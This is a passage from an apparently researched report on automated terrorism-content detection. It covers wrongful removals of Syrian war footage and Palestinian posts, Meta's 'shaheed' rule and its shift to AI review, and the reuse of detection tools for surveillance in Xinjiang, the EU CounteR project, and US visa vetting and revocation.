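A mistaken alert does less damage than a mistaken hash, because it concerns a single link that the platform can open and check. But the difference is shrinking. Tech Against Terrorism's *Disrupting Terrorism since 2015* says TCAP now also archives and hashes verified content and alerts police to imminent threats.

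Platforms removed on average 94% of the Islamist material in TCAP's alerts but only 50% of the far-right material, according to Tech Against Terrorism's *Transparency Report* (2022). The same experts had verified both, so the gap suggests that company rules, or the official lists behind them, cover jihadist groups more fully than far-right ones. A high removal rate does not prove that the alerts were right, since a busy platform may trust the sender without checking.

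### The Syrian war footage

The best-documented mistakes concern videos of the war in Syria. In mid-2017, YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist videos. ITPro's *YouTube wrongly removes Syria conflict videos* quotes the company's statement that the system had more than doubled the number of videos removed for violent extremism, and that it had found over 75% of those removed in the latest month before anyone reported them.

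Syrian activists' channels began to disappear at the same time. The New Arab reported that Hadi al-Khatib had counted some 180 Syria-related channels shut since June 2017. He co-founded the Syrian Archive, which preserves footage that could serve as evidence of crimes by all sides. The group worked with YouTube to restore about 20 of the channels, which held some 400,000 videos.

The training data may help explain the losses. A joint report by EFF, Syrian Archive and Witness gives Islamic State's own videos as an example of what a company would train its software on. An activist's record of an execution may show the same flag, the same victims and even the same footage, so the training data would also need many such records labelled as non-extremist.

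Human review did not prevent wrong removals. According to Human Rights Watch, YouTube said until 2020 that it removed flagged extremist videos only after a person had checked them. If so, reviewers must have approved many of the wrong removals, perhaps because a violent clip without its context looks like propaganda to people as well as to software.

Human review probably still prevented some mistakes. In March 2020, when the pandemic kept staff at home, YouTube announced that software would remove some videos without human review. The Syrian Archive checks every month which of the posts it has saved are still online. The Taipei Times (2020) reported the group's finding that the share of Syrian human rights videos missing from YouTube had risen from 13% to 20% since the start of the year. That is an increase of about half, though the group called it a rough doubling. YouTube acknowledged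 that relying more on software meant removing more videos that might not break its rules.

By March 2021 the Syrian Archive had helped restore more than 650,000 videos, according to AFP's *Activists in race to save digital trace of Syria war* (2021), which shows that YouTube had removed many videos by mistake. Almost a quarter of the archive's collection was still missing from YouTube, though not all of that was YouTube's error, since owners also delete their own videos and some footage breaks the rules on graphic violence. Some mistaken removals are permanent. In 2017 YouTube took down the whole channel of the citizen journalist Al-Mutez Billah, and nobody could have it restored because Islamic State had executed him three years earlier for his reporting.

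Human Rights Watch also checked 5,396 posts and videos cited in its own reports since 2007 and found that 619 (11%) were gone. Such footage has become important in war crimes cases at the International Criminal Court and in European courts. National police can order a company to hand over what it removed, but international investigators usually can't.

### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over evictions in East Jerusalem grew into fighting between Israel and Hamas. Palestinians complained that Meta was removing their posts about it. Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility) to examine whether it had treated Arabic and Hebrew posts fairly.

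BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user than Hebrew content, but more often failed to remove Hebrew content that broke the rules. Meta's software also flagged possible violations far more often in Arabic than in Hebrew. According to BSR, two likely reasons were that Meta's rules incorporate American lists of terrorist organisations and that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew.

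Meta also had too few human reviewers who spoke either language, and on peak days the number of cases rose to as much as ten times the usual level. BSR suspected that the Arabic classifiers made more errors on the Palestinian dialect, and that some Arabic posts went to reviewers who did not understand the dialect.

An employee of a Meta contractor mistakenly added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags after copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. Facebook and Instagram users were using the hashtag for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, which Israeli police had entered a few days before. As a result, Meta hid the hashtag from search results at the height of the crisis.

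Each mistaken removal also gave the user a strike, a penalty that can restrict an account or make it harder to find. The strike stayed in place if the user did not appeal. BSR concluded that Meta had harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression and their ability to report what was happening to them.

BSR published no error rates because it judged Meta's data too weak for formal disclosure, and nobody knew how much content in each language broke the rules. The review is therefore good evidence of the direction of the bias and its probable causes, but not of its size. In *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact*, Meta's human rights director Sissons (2022) committed the company to carrying out 10 of the 21 recommendations in full and four in part. Meta was still studying six and rejected one.

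### One word, "shaheed"

A rule that is too broad causes mistaken removals even when the classifier applies it correctly. Until 2024 Meta removed every post it found that called anyone on its list of dangerous individuals a "shaheed". The Arabic word is usually translated as "martyr", but people also use it for soldiers, accident victims and the victims of terrorist attacks. Meta thought the word probably caused more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. The rule had no exception for journalism, so a newspaper could lose a post that only reported a militant's death, and each removal brought a severe strike against the account.

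Such a rule also affects how the training data is labeled. The classifier may keep associating the word with terrorism after the rule changes, unless Meta corrects the old labels.

In 2020 Meta began reconsidering its blanket ban on calling designated dangerous individuals "shaheed". It had not agreed on a new rule by 2023, when it asked for advice from the Oversight Board, which it funds but does not control. The Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (2024) recommended ending the blanket ban. It said Meta should remove a post that used the word this way only if the post broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a stated intention to carry or use one, or a reference to an attack that Meta had designated. Even then, the post should stay up if it was clearly reporting on, condemning or neutrally discussing the person.

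A minority of the Board disagreed. Some argued that the ban was justified despite the wrongful removals, because terrorist groups do use the word to glorify killers and attract recruits. Others preferred caution because nobody had good data on either the harm or the wrongful removals. CyberWell's *Shaheed* (2024) likewise warned that the change would let more pro-terror content through. That risk is real but limited, because Meta still bans praise for terrorist violence, whatever words it uses.

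Meta tested the proposal on real posts and accepted it in July 2024. Its response, *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024), reports that the three signals caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting speech too much, but gives no figures. Meta refused to publish its classifiers' accuracy by language or region, or the number of entities on its list. SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut, criticised the continued secrecy.

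The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) provides a rare measurement of a rule change's effect. Its staff collected 31,498 posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views. The daily number of these posts was 19.5% higher from October 2024 to April 2025 than from March to August 2024. This fits the expected effect, but the news had also changed. Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah and Hamas in late September and mid-October 2024, which would have prompted many posts about martyrs under any rule. The count also doesn't show how many of the extra posts were harmless. A comparison with similar words whose rules had not changed would have been more convincing.

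### What automation is good for

No workforce could search everything that users upload, but one might be able to check what software finds. The 6.3 million items that Facebook removed in early 2020 amount to about 69,000 a day. If each reviewer can judge 400 items a day, about 170 people could check them all, although a real operation would need more to cover nights, different languages and sudden crises. The volume of uploads is therefore a much stronger reason to automate detection than to automate removal.

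The case for removing content without review is stronger after an attack, because supporters and curious viewers copy the attacker's video, trim it and upload it again within minutes. GIFCT's database holds 90,772 hashes labelled for the Christchurch attack alone. When an attacker live-streamed a stabbing in Odintsovo, near Moscow, on 16 December 2025, members added 6,652 hashes before the end of the year. Reviewers could not compare each upload with all those versions by eye. Blocking first also does the least harm in these cases, since few people have a good reason to post a killer's full recording, and a platform can restore a blocked news report later.

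Automation also reduces how much terrorist propaganda people have to watch. The 170 reviewers in the example would see it every working day and risk the same trauma as annotators. With hash matching, one person has to watch a beheading video once instead of hundreds of times. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the journalist Charles Arthur on the dilemma that critics object both when moderators suffer and when AI replaces them and nobody seems accountable.

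### Fewer people in the loop

In 2025, Meta limited its proactive, automatic enforcement to the most serious violations, which still include terrorist content, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. It also began publishing how often it makes mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), it removed under 1% of all posts and counted under 0.1% as wrongly removed.

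Mistaken removals look rare when they are counted as a share of everything people posted. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* gives Meta's precision, the share of removals that were correct, as above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, so up to 10% of removals on Facebook and about 13% on Instagram were wrong. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports more than 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in three months, or over 570,000 a day. These figures cover all of Meta's rules, so the rate for terrorism could be higher or lower. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes the mistake rate as steady in the last quarter of 2025, except that the number of false positives more than doubled for at least part of that period.

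In 2026 Meta began replacing its human reviewers with AI. By June, AI was doing half of its content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The 90% in that title refers to review work, not staff. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) describes a plan for AI to take over more than 90% of review for certain kinds of content by the end of the year.

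*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports conflicting accounts of how well the new systems work. Meta says its latest tests show that they make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. Employees told the Guardian that the systems often miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and remove posts they should leave up. Both accounts can be true, because an average improvement of 13% could include large gains in English and losses in Palestinian Arabic. Only results by language would settle the matter, and Meta declined to publish such results in 2024.

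YouTube also relies heavily on software to find violations. It removed 12.14 million videos in the third quarter of 2025, and automated systems had flagged 11.89 million of them (98%), according to The Business Standard's *Countries with the highest YouTube video removals*. The share was 93.4% in early 2020. People may have reviewed some of the flagged videos before YouTube removed them, so these figures don't measure how often software alone made the decision.

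### Appeals, archives and audits

Appeals correct some mistakes, but in Facebook's terrorism enforcement they have corrected only a small share. Human Rights Watch collected these figures for January to March 2020:

| Reason for removal | Items removed | Appeals | Restored after appeal | Restored without appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist propaganda | 6.3 million | 180,100 | 22,900 | 199,200 |
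| Organised hate | 4.7 million | 232,900 | 57,300 | 11,300 |
| Hate speech | 9.6 million | 1.3 million | 63,600 | 1,100 |
| Graphic violence | 25.5 million | 479,700 | 119,500 | 1,500 |

Users appealed 3% of the terrorism removals and won 13% of those appeals. Facebook reversed nearly nine times as many removals without an appeal as it did on appeal. A likely explanation is that terrorism enforcement relies heavily on matching posts against lists, so one bad entry can remove many copies and deleting that entry restores them all at once. If so, cleaning up the lists helps more people than processing appeals faster. The number of errors is unknown because some people never appeal. They may not know how, they may fear drawing attention to themselves, or they may have died, as Al-Mutez Billah had.

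An appeal is also less useful if similar software decides it, because the second program is likely to repeat the first one's mistake. Meta had said that people would keep deciding appeals against disabled accounts, but Constantin reported in July, in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (2026), that users who had lost accounts by mistake could often appeal only to more AI. The Oversight Board is now reviewing, for the first time, how Meta disables accounts, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026).

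Meta has made some penalties milder. Since early 2025, users can avoid a strike for a first violation by completing a short lesson, and nearly 3 million people began one within three months. But this option is not available for glorifying dangerous organisations, so it does not help a journalist whom the software mistakes for a supporter. Such users may do better by going through Meta's Trusted Partners, a network of human rights and humanitarian groups that can report problems directly. In the second quarter of 2024, Meta resolved 81% of these groups' cases within five days, which is still a long time during a war. The share had risen from 69% two years earlier, even though Meta received four times as much content from them.

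Archives protect evidence even when the platform is right to remove it. Human Rights Watch proposes an independent body modelled on the American system for child abuse images. Under that system, companies remove the material, keep it for 90 days and send a copy to a national centre that works with police. The Syrian Archive has shown that outsiders can save a great deal without such a law, but it can only copy what it finds before the platforms' software removes it. A permanent collection would also need strict limits on who could search it, because it would contain witnesses' faces and names, which a hostile government could use to identify them.

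Audits could find errors that nobody appeals. The Oversight Board has asked Meta to publish the precision and recall of its terrorism classifiers in a form that can be compared across languages, and to report how many files it has wrongly added to its own matching lists. GIFCT could have independent experts check 1,000 randomly chosen hashes against the original files. If 20 were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 1% and 3%, or roughly 24,000 to 72,000 wrong hashes in a database of 2.4 million.

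## How does a terrorism detector become a surveillance tool?

GIFCT's members use their list of hashes to decide whether a video stays online, but a police force could use the same list to find out who has the video on their phone. Classifiers are just as easy to repurpose, because a score doesn't determine what happens to the person who wrote the post.

Four changes turn moderation into surveillance, and most of them need a decision more than an invention:

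| Change | New technology | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| From public posts to private devices | An app, or a machine that reads phones | To make people submit to the search |
| From judging posts to scoring people | Very little, unless accounts have to be linked to real names | To keep a record of each person's flags |
| From removal to interrogation or arrest | None | To send the flags to the police |
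| From a narrow label to a broad one | None for a list or a language model; retraining for an older classifier | To count more material as terrorist |

A platform that scores posts usually knows which account wrote each one, so it can score people by adding up the scores of their posts. But each additional post also raises a person's chance of being wrongly flagged. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts, and an agency investigates anyone with at least one flagged post. If the errors fall at random, the agency will investigate 87% of people who have written 200 harmless posts. Real errors cluster on people who write about religion or war, so the agency would investigate a larger share of them than of other people.

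A detector's flags can be sent to the police without changing the software, but a threshold that is suitable for choosing posts to review can be much too low to justify an arrest. It is also easier than it used to be to broaden what a detector flags, because a large language model needs only a new definition in its prompt, whereas an older classifier needs new labelled examples, which take time and money to collect.

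### Fifty thousand forbidden files

Police in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, made all four changes. The Chinese government began a "Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism" there in 2014 and intensified it in 2017. In July 2017, a district government in Urumqi, the regional capital, ordered everyone with an Android phone to install an app called Jingwang Weishi, or CleanWebGuard. According to Radio Free Asia's *China Orders Xinjiang's Android Users to Install App That Deletes 'Terrorist' Content*, officials described this as an antiterrorist clean-up of video and audio. They said the app would also delete "illegal religious" material and threatened to prosecute anyone who tried to keep such files. The app's own website advertised it as a family filter against pornography, fraud and viruses.

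Researchers working for the Open Technology Fund, an American organisation, reverse-engineered a version of the app from autumn 2017. When the user opened the app, it searched the phone's storage for pictures, video, audio and text. It computed a cryptographic hash (MD5) of each file and compared it with a list downloaded from a server. If a hash matched, the app reported the file to the server and told the user to delete it. It also sent the server the phone's number and hardware identifiers, even if nothing matched. The researchers found no hidden back door, and the app openly did what its makers had designed it to do. Whoever ran the server could extend the list without changing the app.

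In 2023 Human Rights Watch analysed a copy of the list and the app's search records, both from a leaked police database. The list held about 50,000 files that the police deemed "violent and terrorist". Over nine months in 2017 and 2018 the app made nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones, an average of nine per phone, in a city of 3.5 million people. It found about 11,000 matches, which involved just over 1,000 different files on about 1,400 phones. Human Rights Watch then sorted the matches by content, using the file names and the police's own labels:

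| Content | Share of the matched files | Share of the flagged phones |
|---|---|---|
| Common religious material | 57% | 12% |
| Violent or gruesome material | nearly 9% | nearly 42% |
| Calls for violence | 4% | 4% |
| Overtly political material | not given | 6% |
| Could not be identified | 28% | 48% |

The phone column adds up to more than 100% because one phone can hold several kinds of file. Most of the forbidden files that turned up were religious, including readings of every chapter of the Quran, but only about 170 phones contained religious material, while nearly 600 contained something violent. People flagged for religious files alone were therefore a minority. The file and phone counts probably differ because the Quran has 114 chapters, so one person with a full set of recordings accounts for 114 files, whereas a single gruesome clip can spread to hundreds of phones.

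But having a violent file is weak evidence that someone supports terrorism. Some of the violent files on the list appeared to show murders by Mexican drug cartels. The app found files that called for violence on only about 56 phones, or one in every 21,000 it searched.

The full list went well beyond religion and violence. It included a documentary about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, Uyghur-language broadcasts by Radio Free Asia, wedding songs, and two episodes of a popular Chinese travel show that mentioned the war in Syria. A version for border crossings went further. It searched for al-Qaeda's magazine *Inspire* and weapons manuals, but also for material on fasting during Ramadan, writings by the Dalai Lama and music by a Japanese metal band, according to a Guardian report reproduced in MCLC's *Surveillance app on tourists' phones*.

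### What a perfect match proves

The app looked only for exact copies of files on a list of terrorist material and did not use a learned classifier, so it made hardly any mistakes by the police's standard. It flagged recordings of the Quran because somebody had put them on the list.

A hash list is a labelled dataset, and the Xinjiang list shows that the worst fault in such a dataset may not show up in any measure of accuracy. If the police had tested the app against their own labels, its precision would have been close to 100%. The problem could be found only by examining what the labels covered, as Human Rights Watch did.

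A classifier trained on the same list would probably do more harm. The MD5 search misses a recitation by a different reader, or even the same recording at a different sound quality. A classifier would learn what the recitations have in common and flag new ones. This ability to generalise, which developers usually welcome, would with these labels extend the ban to recordings that no police officer had listed.

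The police also seem to have removed almost nothing from the list. The copy that the New York Times extracted from the border app in July 2019 held 73,314 hashes, over 21,000 more than Human Rights Watch's copy from March 2018. Only 29 files from the earlier copy were missing. Few phone owners would have dared to complain that a file did not belong on the list, and the police had little other reason to check.

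The search records list phones and files, but not what happened to their owners. Other evidence suggests that the consequences could be severe. A Uyghur former detainee told Human Rights Watch about a 60-year-old cellmate who had sent his daughter a recording of an Islamic teaching, which she passed to a friend. The man was serving six years, and his daughter was sentenced to three. This is a single secondhand account, but leaked official lists also give possession of such files as a reason for detention.

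### From files to families

Chinese police made people at checkpoints plug their phones into readers called "anti-terrorism swords", which copied contacts and messages and checked files against a list of prohibited items. The Intercept's *Millions of Leaked Police Files Detail Suffocating Surveillance of China’s Uyghur Minority* (2021) cites a police report from one Urumqi neighbourhood of about 30,000 people. In one week of April 2018, officers there searched 2,057 people with these readers and reported no suspects. Residents complained of being checked three times in one night, and some switched to older phones.

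The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is a policing system that collects information on everyone in Xinjiang and flags people for officials to investigate. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) draws on a security company's analysis of the app officials use to access the system. The IJOP checked for unusually high electricity use, phones registered to somebody else, and the use of any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp. Officials also had to look for violent videos and the families of suicide bombers. But most of what the system flagged had no clear connection with terrorism, and Human Rights Watch concluded that fighting terrorism was not its central purpose.

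The Aksu list is a spreadsheet of more than 2,000 people from one part of Aksu prefecture, all apparently flagged by the IJOP and sent to "political education" camps between 2016 and 2018. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) reports that Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 of their relatives on it. The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for detaining about 10% of the people listed, just over 200, but did not accuse any of them of committing, plotting, inciting or supporting violence.

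Only about one in five of those 200, or 2% of the whole list, had downloaded or shared forbidden content. The rest were relatives of someone who had, or of someone detained for terrorism or extremism. A hash match on one phone can put a whole family under suspicion, even without software that predicts behaviour. Others on the list had studied the Quran without permission, travelled outside Aksu or simply been born after 1980. One woman, "Ms. T", had received four calls from her sister's foreign number.

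The list records the authorities' own reasons for detaining people, which makes it better evidence of their criteria than any outsider's estimate. But it covers only people they detained, so it can't show how many others they investigated and let go. It also doesn't identify the forbidden files.

Officials later used the IJOP's data to screen applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and to choose "politically reliable" people for a scheme that sends Uyghurs to factories elsewhere in China. Once a government has a record of everybody's supposed loyalty, officials need only permission to access it to use it for a new purpose.

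China justifies all this as counterterrorism. When journalists published leaked documents about the camps in 2019, its embassy in London called them "pure fabrication and fake news", according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. The embassy described the camps as vocational training centres for preventing terrorism. The authorities have claimed their systems target terrorists "with precision". The file list did contain Islamic State propaganda, and a government has good reason to look for people preparing attacks. But the claim of precision is inconsistent with searching 1.2 million phones to find 56 with calls for violence, and with detaining a woman for talking to her sister.

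### The many purposes of CounteR

A tool can take on several purposes without any such abuse. CounteR, a project funded by the European Union from 2021 to 2024, developed software to detect radical content online. The COUNTER dataset also came from this project. Riabi and colleagues describe it as training data for a detector on a platform meant to help moderate radical content.

In their ethics statement, however, Riabi and colleagues say that one motivation for their work was to monitor discussions and identify at-risk users in extremist communities. They think the models are best used within broader intelligence-gathering systems, where the models would supply context and people would make the judgements. They also warn that somebody could use the technology to profile individuals or prosecute them pre-emptively, which they call a "gross misuse" because the models make mistakes.

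Other participants describe the project differently. SESAR Lab's *COUNTER* says police, internet providers and social media platforms would all use the tool, partly to remove terrorist content. European Institute's *CounteR (Countering Radicalisation for a Safer World)* (2021) says the tool would identify groups of radicalisers and "vulnerable individuals with potential to be radicalised". According to Latvian State Police's *CounteR*, the finished platform works in 12 languages and monitors the open, deep and dark web.

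The project's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, published on CORDIS, the EU's website for research results, describes experiments to estimate an individual's level of radicalisation from their social network. The network analysis was also meant to identify the individuals who were a community's "main actors". Yet the project officially responded to worries about surveillance by saying that the system would target "hotspots" of radicalisation and not individuals.

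Even without those experiments, finding hotspots would come close to identifying people. Suppose the software labels a forum a hotspot because 60 of its 500 members often post radical content. It has to score the members' posts to determine this, so the 60 accounts are already in its data. The project replaced identifying details with invented ones, and it had a legal framework and a strategy against discrimination. These measures protect people as long as police can't trace an altered post back to the original, which is hard to guarantee when the original is public.

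Identifying people at risk can also help them. The project's planners hoped that police and community workers would use its results for prevention programmes instead of relying only on surveillance. A teenager whom a recruiter has begun to groom may be much better off if a youth worker calls early. But the same score could lead to a visit from a detective, and the model doesn't determine whether the youth worker or the detective receives the teenager's name. None of the project's descriptions mentions a prosecution based on its output.

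Riabi and colleagues are right to warn against profiling, but their reason, that the models are inaccurate, is too narrow. That objection weakens as the models improve. Even a perfect detector of radical posts would reveal only what somebody had written, and prosecutors who used it to pre-empt crimes would be punishing people for acts they had not committed.

### The American plan for "extreme vetting"

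In July 2017 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) invited technology companies to discuss software that would predict what people would do. According to agency documents described in The Intercept's *These Are the Technology Firms Lining Up to Build Trump’s “Extreme Vetting” Program* (2017), the software was to estimate each visa applicant's probability of becoming a "positively contributing member of society" and assess whether the applicant intended to commit crimes or terrorist acts. It would keep checking foreign visitors throughout their stay, using social media, blogs, academic websites and anything else on the public internet.

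ICE had a practical reason to want automation, because one of its units was reviewing more than a million leads a year and sending about 8,400 to field offices for investigation. A spokesperson quoted in The Daily Beast's *Algorithm May Decide Who Is a Contributing Member of Society* said that the government had to keep out terrorists and criminals, and that ICE was only asking what technology existed. But when a company warned that civil liberties lawyers had stopped a similar FBI project, ICE answered, "We will continue to do it until someone says that we can't." The agency expected fewer obstacles than the FBI because its targets were not citizens.

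More than 100 organisations and technology experts opposed the plan that November. They argued that no software could measure such traits, so the system would be ineffective and biased. They also warned that it would make political decisions look scientifically objective, and that visitors who knew about it might censor themselves online. In a letter published by Human Rights Watch (2017), the coalition also objected that the contractor would have to produce at least 10,000 investigative leads a year. Such a quota sets the number of suspects before anyone knows how many people are dangerous. If only 50 were, at least 9,950 of the leads would be about people who were not.

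The training data would have been an even bigger problem. *The National Vetting Enterprise* (Sharma, 2019) explains that such a model would learn by trial and error, with a person confirming whether it was right to give an applicant a red or green light. The labels would then be officials' opinions. Nobody could check the red lights against what happened later, because an applicant the United States turns away never gets the chance to contribute to American society or harm it. The model could become very good at imitating officials without being able to predict what applicants would do.

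In February 2017, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported on four attempts to use social media to screen immigrants. According to Sharma, the tools struggled to find derogatory information, rank leads, or even match accounts to the right applicants.

ICE dropped the plan for machine learning in May 2018, as the Brennan Center's *ICE Abandons Efforts for Social Media Vetting Algorithm* (2018) reported. Critics had wanted this result, but the agency did not accept their argument and said only that it could find no ready-made product that was good enough. In August the government awarded General Dynamics a $113 million contract, which included 180 analysts to screen the social media of people the department had already identified as leads. Human Rights Watch's *US Immigration Officials Pull Plug on High-Tech ‘Extreme Vetting’* (2018) pointed out that human screeners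 would keep using the same potentially discriminatory criteria.

ICE's stated reason for stopping is weaker now, because a large language model can read a visitor's posts in dozens of languages and answer whether they suggest a threat. The US government returned to AI screening of visa holders' posts in 2025. The critics' objection still applies, because a fluent answer about someone's future conduct is not evidence that the prediction is accurate.

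### Does human oversight solve the problem?

Riabi and colleagues say that humans must oversee any use of these tools, and many developers and agencies say the same. Oversight can catch some mistakes, but people were already checking the output of both the American and the Chinese systems. ICE's existing system gave each visa applicant a red or green light, and an officer always reviewed the result before passing it to the consulate.

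In Xinjiang, officials had to verify the IJOP's flags before anyone went to a camp. The system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017, according to a leaked bulletin published in Inkyfada's *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 14* (2019). After checking them, officials criminally detained 706 and sent 15,683 to "education and training", so at least 67% of those flagged lost their freedom. Officials put another 2,096 under preventive surveillance, according to The Irish Times' *China Cables*.

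A developer who counted every confirmed flag as correct would report a precision of at least 67%. That figure would not show that the software was accurate, because the officials who confirmed the flags used the same criteria as the software.

An official who worked with the IJOP described the checks to Human Rights Watch. At first, anyone an official marked as suspicious during an evaluation went into custody. Officers were later given arrest quotas, which they filled by arresting drunkards, brawlers and people they considered lazy and accusing them of extremism. Later still, there were too many flags to check properly, so officials asked villagers leading questions, such as whether they had been working in the fields, and recorded that everything was fine. This is a single account, but it is believable because the IJOP app graded officials on how well they completed their tasks. The checks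 seem to have depended more on pressure from superiors than on evidence about the person.

A reviewer who finds nothing suspicious may still be unable to clear the person flagged. The Intercept describes a man in Urumqi whom police investigated after the IJOP flagged a chat group for people seeking free travel. He had no criminal record and had never heard of the group, and the officers wrote that he behaved well and that they had no suspicion of him. They still sent his phone to an internet unit, entered him in the system and had the neighbourhood monitor him.

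Human review is best at catching misreadings, such as a news report that a classifier has labeled as propaganda. Reviewers need enough time, evidence beyond the flag itself, and the freedom to reject the flag without penalty. But review cannot fix a bad rule. An officer in Urumqi who double-checked a match would only have confirmed that the phone contained a chapter of the Quran. To prevent that kind of harm, someone outside the agency must be able to limit what goes on the list, whose devices the police may search, and what they may do with a match. People who are flagged also need a way to find out and challenge the decision, whereas those on the Aksu list had no lawyer or hearing.

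## Can the terrorist label be turned against political opponents?

The authority that writes a detector's rules can turn the terrorist label against political opponents by widening what counts as support for terrorism. The detector may then apply the wider rule without a mistake, as the police app in Xinjiang did with recordings of the Quran. By contrast, a detector that flags a news report about Hamas makes an error if its rules allow such reports.

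Suppose foreign students write 1,000 posts about the war in Gaza. Ten praise Hamas's attack on Israel of 7 October 2023, 190 criticise Israel or call for a boycott, and 800 do neither. A program that flags both the praise and the criticism has a precision of 5% if its target is praise for the attack. If a government decides that the criticism also counts as support for Hamas, precision rises to 100%, although the program still flags the same 200 posts. Better training data would reduce errors but would only make this kind of targeting more efficient. Evidence of such targeting has to come from outside the test results, mainly from what officials write to each other and whom they pursue.

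### "Catch and Revoke"

Lawsuits have produced a good deal of such evidence about the United States. In March 2025, senior State Department officials told the news site Axios about a programme called "Catch and Revoke". Axios' *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* reported that it would include AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts for signs of sympathy with terrorism after the October 2023 attack. A post that appeared to endorse the attack and looked "pro-Hamas" could be grounds for revoking a visa. Officials also planned to search government databases for arrests and check news reports of demonstrations and Jewish students' lawsuits.

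The government had two main reasons. President Trump signed an order in January 2025 to keep out foreigners who planned attacks, supported designated terrorists or held a "hateful ideology". Another order responded to what he called an unprecedented wave of antisemitic discrimination, vandalism and violence, especially on campuses. A senior official told Axios that it would be negligent to ignore public information about visa applicants when AI tools could help examine it. The official added that a check of 100,000 people in the student visa system found no visas revoked under President Biden after an arrest or suspension. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many students had been arrested or suspended.

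Very little about the software is public. Three labour unions that are suing the government say that the State Department or parts of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) use five products: SocialNet, ONYX, Babel X, Skopenow and Cobwebs. The U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss the Complaint* (2026) summarises this allegation without confirming it. It denies that a single programme exists and says the unions have combined the work of several agencies that use different technologies for different purposes. Outsiders still don't know what definition of "pro-Hamas" the software applied, what threshold it used, how many accounts it flagged or how many flags led to a revocation. They therefore cannot calculate its precision or tell whether it picked out anyone who later lost a visa.

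The State Department announced in August 2026 that it had revoked more than 175,000 visas since January 2025, but that total doesn't show how large a role AI played. *The Trump Administration Has Revoked More Than 175,000 Visas* (Greene, 2026) reports that the department attributed the majority to criminal activity, mainly assault, drunk driving, theft and drug crimes. The department gave no evidence for the individual cases it described, but nothing suggests that software reading social media posts led to most of the revocations.

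### The private list behind the dossiers

The clearest account of how officials chose people comes from *AAUP v. Rubio*, a case that the American Association of University Professors and the Middle East Studies Association brought in Massachusetts, in which officials had to testify under oath. According to press reports of the testimony and documents, summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, about ten analysts compiled reports on student protesters. The analysts came from Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of DHS that normally pursues drug smugglers and human traffickers. They were told to look for crimes and immigration violations, and to pay special attention to anything "pro-Hamas". They wrote more than 100 reports and referred dozens of cases to the State Department.

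The analysts compiled dossiers on about 100 foreign students and scholars. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, an anonymously run website that publishes profiles of pro-Palestinian activists and had flagged more than 75 of them. Critics accuse the site of doxxing, or exposing people's personal details so that others can harass them. The analysts used the site as a researcher uses a list of seed accounts, but its compilers were campaigners whom nobody could question about their criteria.

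Software played no visible part in the best-known cases. The government says it did not use any surveillance technology or screening programme to identify the three permanent residents in the unions' complaint, Mahmoud Khalil, Mohsen Mahdawi and Yunseo Chung, and it cites the findings in the Massachusetts case. All three had been students at Columbia University and had taken part in pro-Palestinian activism. The government has a reason to play down surveillance, since the lawsuit is about surveillance, but the testimony about Canary Mission supports its account. The dossiers cover only about 100 people, though, and by late March 2025 the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, estimated that he had signed more than 300 letters revoking visas, some for criminal activity and others for what he called foreign policy views. The records do not show how officials found the rest.

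Internal memos are the strongest evidence that the targeting was deliberate. Officials recommended deporting five people, in nearly every case because of campus protests and public writing: Khalil, Mahdawi, Chung, Rümeysa Öztürk and Badar Khan Suri. They acknowledged in the memos that a court might regard this as protected speech, and that the five probably could not be deported under the law on material support for terrorism. A DHS spokesperson nevertheless said publicly that Öztürk, a doctoral student at Tufts University, had "engaged in activities in support of" Hamas. She had co-written an article in the student newspaper criticising the university's response to demands from pro-Palestinian activists.

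The government relied instead on a law that lets the Secretary of State seek the removal of a foreigner whose presence could seriously harm American foreign policy. Officials spoke of terrorism in public, but this law did not require them to prove any link to a terrorist group.

### What the courts have decided

In September 2025 Judge William Young ruled in *AAUP v. Rubio* that the two departments had targeted noncitizens mainly for pro-Palestinian speech that the First Amendment protects, and had done so to frighten others into silence. In January 2026 he cancelled the policy. He also ruled that if the government changes the immigration status of a member who had joined either association by the end of September 2025, the court will presume it was retaliating for the member's speech unless the government proves otherwise. The case is on appeal, and the government's latest filing, *Government's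 Response and Reply* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), is dated 29 October.

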